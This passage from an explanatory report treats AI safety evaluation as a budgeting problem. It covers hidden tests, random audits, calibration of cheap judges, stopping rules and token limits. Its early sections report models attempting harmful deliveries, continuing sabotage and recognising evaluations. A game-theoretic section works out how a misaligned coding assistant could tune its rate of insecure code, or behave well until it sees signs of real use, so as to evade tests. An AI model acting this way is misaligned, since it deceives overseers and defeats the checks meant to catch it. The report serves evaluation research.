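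A new model version can behave very differently on a test even if it wasn't trained on it. In AISI's exercises with OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted deliveries rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. An assessor who dropped the test after GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs would have missed the increase. GPT-5.5's transcripts contained a warning, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, and a more capable model might overcome those.

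A different UK AISI test measured whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI urged caution because models increasingly recognise evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists among its limitations the possibility of sudden changes with scale and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

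### When collecting information does harm

The earlier proof that information cannot have negative expected value assumed that the assessor can ignore the information and that buying a test doesn't change the probability of harm. If a developer reacts to the purchase, the assessor can't undo that reaction by ignoring the result.

Suppose the assessor announces test A. The developer moves staff from general safety work to passing it, which raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.2% to 0.3% and lowers the test's catch rate from 50% to 25%. These are the expected losses, in millions of dollars:

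| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never announce the test, and release | 0.200 |
| Announce it and act on the result | 0.276 |
| Announce it and ignore the result | 0.300 |

Once the developer has reacted, using the result is better than ignoring it, but the assessor would have done better without the test. The reaction can also help, as in the earlier deterrence example, where the prospect of a test kept a developer from neglecting safety. To value a test that others know about, the assessor has to compare the scenarios with and without it, including what everyone would do in each.

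### Evaluation as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, can account for these reactions. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, only if every test is clean, deploys it for 10,000 uses. The company starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code in actual use.

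Suppose there is a 50% probability that an assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests would reduce that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could recognise every test and behave well in it, the probability would stay at 50%.

Now suppose it cannot distinguish tests from real use at all, so one failure rate *p* applies to both. If it gains 1 from each insecure program in use and nothing from anything else, its best choice maximises

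$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\, p$$

The answer is *p* = 1/1,001. At that rate, a misaligned assistant passes every test 37% of the time and then writes roughly ten insecure programs. Passing every test lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%, a much smaller drop than the fixed 1% rate implied.

Doubling the tests does not improve detection in this model, but it halves the damage. The assistant does best by halving its failure rate, so it still passes 37% of the time but writes about five insecure programs instead of ten. An assessor who measured value by the change in the probability of misalignment would wrongly conclude that the extra tests were worthless.

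The result is fragile, because by the same mathematics the assistant would never risk writing an insecure program if it valued writing a secure one even a thousandth as much. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees unmistakable signs of whether it is in a test or in real use. If such signs are common in real use, its best policy may be to behave well until it sees one, in which case no number of tests will catch it. If the signs are common only in tests, tests without them can still catch it. Spending money on making tests resemble real use may therefore achieve more than spending it on running more tests.

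Kovařík and colleagues present these as simplified illustrations and warn against applying their conclusions directly to reality. The models leave out the cost of testing, and most of them assume the company notices every insecure program.

### The price of hidden tests, audits and access

Hidden tests make it harder for developers to train towards a score, so the past relationship between the score and harm is more likely to hold. But the questions are expensive to replace. AISI's £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology evaluations would cost about £240,000 per release if the questions stayed secret for four releases, and £950,000 if they stayed secret for only one. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

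A hidden test may still look like a test to the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tasks that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data, though a more capable model may do better. Realism can also be dangerous. The July exercise had internet access, and real people became targets. AISI no longer gives its cyber tests internet access by default. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, which limits how realistic they can be.

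Random audits of actual use avoid much of the recognition problem. If auditors choose sessions at random after they end, the model cannot tell from a session whether someone will read it. In the opening example, 1,000 audited sessions would contain about two failures if the true rate were 0.2% and about 20 if it were 2%, which is enough to tell the explanations apart. At half an hour per session and $100 an hour, the audit would cost $50,000. But it can start only once the model is in use, at least inside the company, it intrudes on users' privacy, and it counts only the failures that auditors recognise.

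Auditors can sample a developer's test logs in the same way. If a developer has left 20 serious findings out of its report, auditors who read a random 10% of all its logs have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. This requires the developer to keep complete logs and trust the auditors with confidential material.

Access for outsiders mainly requires skilled staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the October assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, that is about $160,000, half the price of the repeated benchmark sweep. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which supplied free computing tokens and its employees' time.

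Access may also reduce an evaluator's independence. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. An evaluator who fears losing access might soften a finding, which would add source bias to the outside reviews. A legal right of inspection would remove that fear, though inspectors would still need enough staff to use it.

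## Choosing the next measurement under a budget

An assessor with money left after a round of testing has to decide what to buy next. This requires knowing what another purchase would add to the estimate, but the retrospective values describe only how past purchases changed it.

In the three-source example, the red team had the highest retrospective value, but a second exercise would probably surprise the assessor less because the estimate has already moved towards the first one's result. The typing error described earlier raised the red team's value more than fivefold, so an assessor who bought more data from the most influential source would have spent more on red-teaming because of the error.

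The prospective values from that analysis are no better as a guide to which measurement to buy, because they measure the loss from removing a source. The benchmark's prospective value was 0.500, but running it again is worth at most 0.167. None of these figures accounts for price.

### The procedure

A buyer can instead work through these steps:

1. Fit the statistical model to all the data so far, with each source's bias as one of the unknowns.
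2. List the purchases that the budget allows, including different sizes of the same source, studies that measure a source's bias, and packages of several sources.
3. For each purchase, simulate the data it would produce and calculate its prospective value with the regression method described earlier.
4. Compare that value with the price.
5. Make the best purchase, or stop if nothing is worth its price.
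6. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

How to compare value with price depends on the units. If the value is in dollars, the assessor subtracts the price, which gives what Jackson and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. Test A from the release example is worth $49,000, so at a price of $20,000 its net benefit is $29,000. If the value is a reduction in variance and the budget is fixed, the assessor can divide by the price and look for the largest reduction per dollar, though some measurement will always rank first, even when none is worth buying. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) allows for both cases, since a cost can either lower the reward or count only towards a spending limit.

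The assessor can rule out some purchases without simulating them. Kaur calculates the largest factor by which any one result can change the odds under a given testing budget. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.001% or 0.0005%. A run of 1,000 prompts without a harmful answer changes the odds by only 0.5%, which would rarely affect a decision. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites this way and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

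### Prices and persistent bias

After one reading from each source, the variance of θ in the three-source example is 0.5. Suppose another benchmark run costs $10,000, another red-team exercise $50,000 and another set of incident records $5,000. If every new reading has an independent error, a second benchmark run raises the total precision from 2 to 3. The variance falls to 0.333, so the value of the run is 0.167.

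Now suppose that part of each source's error repeats. The benchmark's error variance of 1 consists of 0.9 for persistent bias and 0.1 for noise. The red team's variance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5, and the incident records' variance of 4 splits into 1 and 3. The current estimate and its variance are the same as before, because a single reading has the same total error either way. But averaging two readings now reduces only the noise. For a source with bias variance $v_b$ and noise variance $v_e$, a second reading is worth

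$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2 - \dfrac{1}{v_b+v_e} + \dfrac{1}{v_b+v_e/2}}$$

| Purchase | Price | Value if errors are independent | Per $10,000 | Value with persistent bias | Per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $10,000 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Red team | $50,000 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Incidents | $5,000 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.070 |

The benchmark gives the best value for money if errors are independent, but the incident records do if bias is persistent, because most of their error is noise that more records would average out. In that case, even an unlimited number of benchmark runs would be worth only 0.026, less than one more set of incident records.

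The incident records may still not be worth buying. If the assessor would pay $100,000 to reduce the variance by 1, the records are worth about $3,500 but cost $5,000. The other two purchases are worse, so the assessor should buy nothing. If the assessor had assumed independent errors, they would have valued a second benchmark run at $16,700 and bought it.

### Paying to learn a bias

Learning the benchmark's bias exactly would reduce its error variance from 1 to 0.1 and the variance of θ from 0.5 to 0.09. This reduction of 0.41 in the variance of θ is over thirty times the value of another run. Jackson and colleagues call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. It is an upper limit on the value of any data that inform only the bias. A calibration study could provide such data by running the benchmark on older AI models whose rates of harm are already known. A more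 realistic study might leave a bias variance of 0.2, in which case the study would be worth 0.27.

Calibration is sometimes worth less than more data. Learning the incident records' bias exactly would be worth only 0.02, because noise makes up most of their error. In the earlier audit example, the audit was worth far more than extra reports because the 40 existing reports had already averaged out most of the noise.

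Cheap AI judges are a real example of the same trade-off. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five AI systems on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 as the accurate grader at 16 times the cost of the cheap judge. The 95% confidence intervals based on the cheap judge's raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. After calibration against some of the accurate grades, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

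When only 5% of the answers had accurate grades, uncertainty about the calibration made up about 90% of the total variance, so more cheap scores would have been almost useless. Landesberg and Narayan derive a square-root rule for dividing the budget. If *n* cheap scores contribute a variance of *a*/*n* and *m* accurate grades contribute *b*/*m*, the best ratio is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{a}\times\frac{\text{price of a cheap score}}{\text{price of an accurate grade}}}$$

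Their figures imply that *b*/*a* is about 0.45, which gives a ratio of 17%. Raising the ratio from 5% to 17% would give the same precision for about a quarter less money.

A calibration can also fail on a new system. It held for three of the other systems but not for one deliberately instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it misjudged by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting a few accurate grades for each new system to check whether the calibration still applies. An assessor who calibrates a benchmark on older AI models should do the same for each new model.

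### When buying one thing at a time fails

Suppose the realistic calibration study costs $40,000. It is then worth 0.067 per $10,000, just below the 0.070 for incident records. An assessor with exactly $40,000 who always buys the data with the best value per dollar will start with incident records and then be unable to afford the study. Spending the whole budget on eight more sets of records leaves a variance of 0.40, whereas the calibration study alone would have left 0.23.

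The assessor could avoid this mistake by comparing the plan with the best single purchase, but that does not help when two purchases are worth little unless made together. Suppose a new benchmark has little noise, 0.1, but a bias variance of 20 because nobody knows how its scores relate to harm. Running the benchmark alone is worth 0.012, and a calibration study alone is worth nothing. Together they are worth 0.31 if the study again leaves a bias variance of 0.2. An assessor who scores purchases one at a time may never consider the pair.

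Krause and Guestrin warn that this one-at-a-time approach, known as greedy selection, has no performance guarantee in general. They also prove that finding the best set of observations is intractable even for some fairly simple networks of variables. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) identifies conditions under which information has diminishing returns, such as when the sources are independent once the target is known. Greedy selection then does nearly as well as the best set. But this result applies to reducing uncertainty, not to improving decisions. For example, neither of two tests like test B in the release example improves the decision without the other, even though their errors are independent.

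*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) deals with a similar failure by scoring batches of measurements. An AI assessor can do this easily because the list of realistic purchases is short. Scoring ten purchases individually and in all 45 pairs takes only 55 calculations.

### What looking back adds

Retrospective values are useful in planning because they can test the model that produces the prospective values. If the model is right, the two are equal on average, so an assessor can add up both over past assessments and compare the totals:

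$$B = \frac{\text{total retrospective value}}{\text{total prospective value}}$$

If *B* stays above 1, results are moving the estimate more than the model predicts, perhaps because the model understates the errors or omits changes in a source's bias. If *B* stays below 1, the model may overstate the errors or treat related sources as independent. Separate totals for benchmarks, red-team exercises and incident records would show which part of the model to correct before the next purchase.

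Totals are more reliable than an average of surprise ratios because a source with almost no expected influence can have a very large ratio. In Ukraine, the ratios for the bias of the network method averaged 1.19, but Parsons and colleagues note that the NGO data inflated this average while hardly affecting the estimate.

In the three-source example the totals are 0.43 and 0.74, so *B* is 0.58. One assessment is far too little evidence to act on. Suppose an assessor has results for one source from ten independent assessments, with the same prospective value each time. If the model is right, *B* will fall between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of such records. If the squared shifts are twice as large as the model predicts, a test at the 5% level has about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. With thirty assessments, the chance rises to 86%, but an assessor who evaluates four major models a year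 would need more than seven years to collect them.

Results from the same assessment provide less evidence than the same number of independent results, because every leave-one-out calculation reuses the same data. In the example, the three sources together are about as informative for a backtest as 1.6 independent results. It is better to record each source's prospective value before buying it and its retrospective value when the data arrive. The successive surprises are then independent in a Gaussian model, and the assessor cannot adjust the forecast after seeing the result.

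The backtest should use squared error even if the assessor chooses purchases by their effect on the release decision. Test A leaves that decision unchanged in 95% of releases, so a backtest based on the decision would consist mostly of zeros. Neither backtest can detect an error that all the sources share.

### Simpler rules and their savings

Many evaluators have no model that connects their sources to harm. Their simplest rule is to give each source a fixed share of the budget. In the three-source example, $65,000 buys one more reading from each source and leaves a variance of 0.44. The step-by-step procedure, with the $40,000 calibration study among its options, would leave 0.18. That advantage depends on knowing how much of each source's error is persistent. Fixed shares don't require this knowledge, and they keep an evaluator from spending the whole budget on one source because of a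 mistaken model.

Other rules save money within a source. *Knowing When to Stop*, by AISI's Toby Pilditch, describes optstop, a software tool that ends an evaluation once its 97% credible interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned attempts each, with a target width of five percentage points, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, with an average of 81%. The scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

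All nine trials planned ten attempts at each of about 200 items, so an evaluation that starts with fewer repetitions would save less. One run stopped after 54 attempts, so it covered at most 54 of the items. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

An interval of five percentage points is also much too wide for rare failures. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop requires an interval of one percentage point. In a simple model with a flat prior, reaching that width takes about 350 attempts without a failure, instead of 70. But 350 such attempts are still too few to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

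Kher and colleagues estimate how many prompts a system passes with more than a given probability, such as 90%. After each answer, their method picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction in the variance of that number, which is the prospective value of one more attempt. Compared with running every prompt equally often, it needed 43–44% fewer answers on two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on a test of conversation. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed no fewer answers when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because nearly all the prompts took many attempts to confirm as above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer.

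A method can also aim to find the most damaging failures instead of producing the most precise estimate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, give more trials to scenarios such as irreversible payments. With 50 trials, equal to 6% of their scenarios, they found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the number of scenarios. The raw failure rate from such a search would be too high, so an assessor estimating the failure rate has to account for how the search chose its scenarios.

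Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine a cheap rater that grades everything with an accurate one that grades a random share *p*. If the accurate ratings have variance *V* and the cheap rater's mean squared error is *M*, the best share is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cheap price}}{\text{accurate price}}\times\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

Suppose an accurate rating costs $10 and a cheap one costs $0.10, half the ratings are yes and half are no, and the cheap rater is wrong 10% of the time. The accurate rater should then grade 8% of the answers, and the evaluation costs about half as much as using the accurate rater alone. If the cheap rater is wrong 25% of the time, it isn't worth using.

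A refined version of this method sends answers to the accurate rater more often when the cheap one is unsure. In an experiment estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, it needed about 40% of the usual budget when the researchers could set it up with data from comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when they had to start from scratch with 200 fully graded examples. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to several raters with different prices.

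Sophisticated methods for selecting measurements do not always beat random sampling. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studies how to choose a software agent when every evaluation costs money, cites a finding that simple random sampling remains a strong baseline, particularly for systems unlike those tested before. New frontier models may well fall into this category.

Stopping rules and better prompt selection make it cheaper to reduce noise, but they don't change the source bias. In the example, an 81% saving would cut the cost of the benchmark run from $10,000 to $1,900 and raise its value per $10,000 from 0.013 to 0.067, still slightly below that of the incident records.

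### When a cheaper run is more biased

An evaluator can also cut costs by letting the AI model do less work on each task. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and a model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it could have finished with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these limits matter by giving six frontier models much larger token budgets than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

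| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A test of hacking ability with a small token budget could therefore miss the capability that an assessor most needs to know about.

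Suppose a model would solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks with a large token budget and 38% with a small one, which is about the average gap on FrontierMath. For the same money, the assessor can run 100 tasks with the large budget or 1,000 with the small one. The large-budget estimate has a typical error of 5 points, while the small-budget estimate has sampling noise of only 1.5 points but is 12 points too low. Adding the average gap back would not solve the problem, because the gains on FrontierMath varied between models by a reported spread of 11 points.

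An assessor should therefore treat each combination of benchmark and token limit as a separate option with its own cost and bias. On HealthBench, the small limit is almost as good as the large one, so spending more on tokens would be a waste. On FrontierMath, the assessor could run all the tasks with the small limit and a random sample of them with the large one. This is the same approach as using a few accurate ratings to correct a cheap judge's scores.

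The correction may need updating for each generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably, so a fixed limit may understate capability by more each year. But their figures may exaggerate what ordinary users would see. They counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and in half of the main runs the model was told whether each answer was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

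### Checking the ranking before spending

Each ranking depends on assumptions that the data may be unable to settle. The two London HIV surveys, for example, swapped ranks under different assumptions. Before buying, the assessor should recalculate the ranking with other plausible biases, losses and links between the sources and θ.

In the three-source example, the choice between the benchmark and the incident records depends on how much of the benchmark's error is noise. Noise made up 10% of that error in the persistent-bias case, but the benchmark gives better value for money if the share is more than about 49%. The result is less sensitive to price, since the incident records would remain the better choice until they cost about $27,000.

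Changing the loss function affects the choice of measurement more. Suppose the assessor plans to release the model and will delay only if the estimate of θ rises from 1.31 to above 2. One more set of incident records has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of moving the estimate that far, while the $40,000 calibration study has a 9% chance. The incident records therefore have almost no value for this decision, even though the two options were almost equal in variance reduction per dollar.

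The ranking can also reverse when the assessor is planning for the next AI model. Jackson and colleagues note that valuing a future survey requires a model of how the target will change in the meantime. If the next model's θ differs from the current one's by an unknown amount with variance 1, and every source keeps the same bias, a benchmark reading of the new model has a value of 0.92, because the bias affects both models' scores and cancels out of the difference between them. A red-team exercise has a value of 0.66, and a set of incident records, perhaps from a limited release, has a value of 0.38. Per $10,000, the values are 0.92 for the benchmark, 0.75 for the incident records and 0.13 for the red team. But if the benchmark's bias also shifts between models, with a variance of 1, the benchmark's value per $10,000 falls to 0.50 and the incident records rank first.

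*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies a similar check to choosing AI models for different kinds of work. It tests whether the choice stays the same under every evaluator error the analyst considers plausible. It proves that an evaluator's consistent preference for one model has the same effect on the ratings as an equal difference in quality. More ratings from the same evaluator will not reveal the size of that preference, so the analyst has to assume how large it could be.

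In the three-source example, a second red-team exercise at $50,000 is the worst value for money among the repeat purchases under every change to the biases and the target. This is the only conclusion about the repeat purchases that holds throughout, and the assessor can act on it unless the exercise would search for kinds of failure that the statistical model leaves out. The choice between the benchmark and the incident records depends on the biases and the target, so before spending much on either, the assessor should find out how much of the benchmark's error repeats and whether its bias has stayed the same from one AI model to the next.
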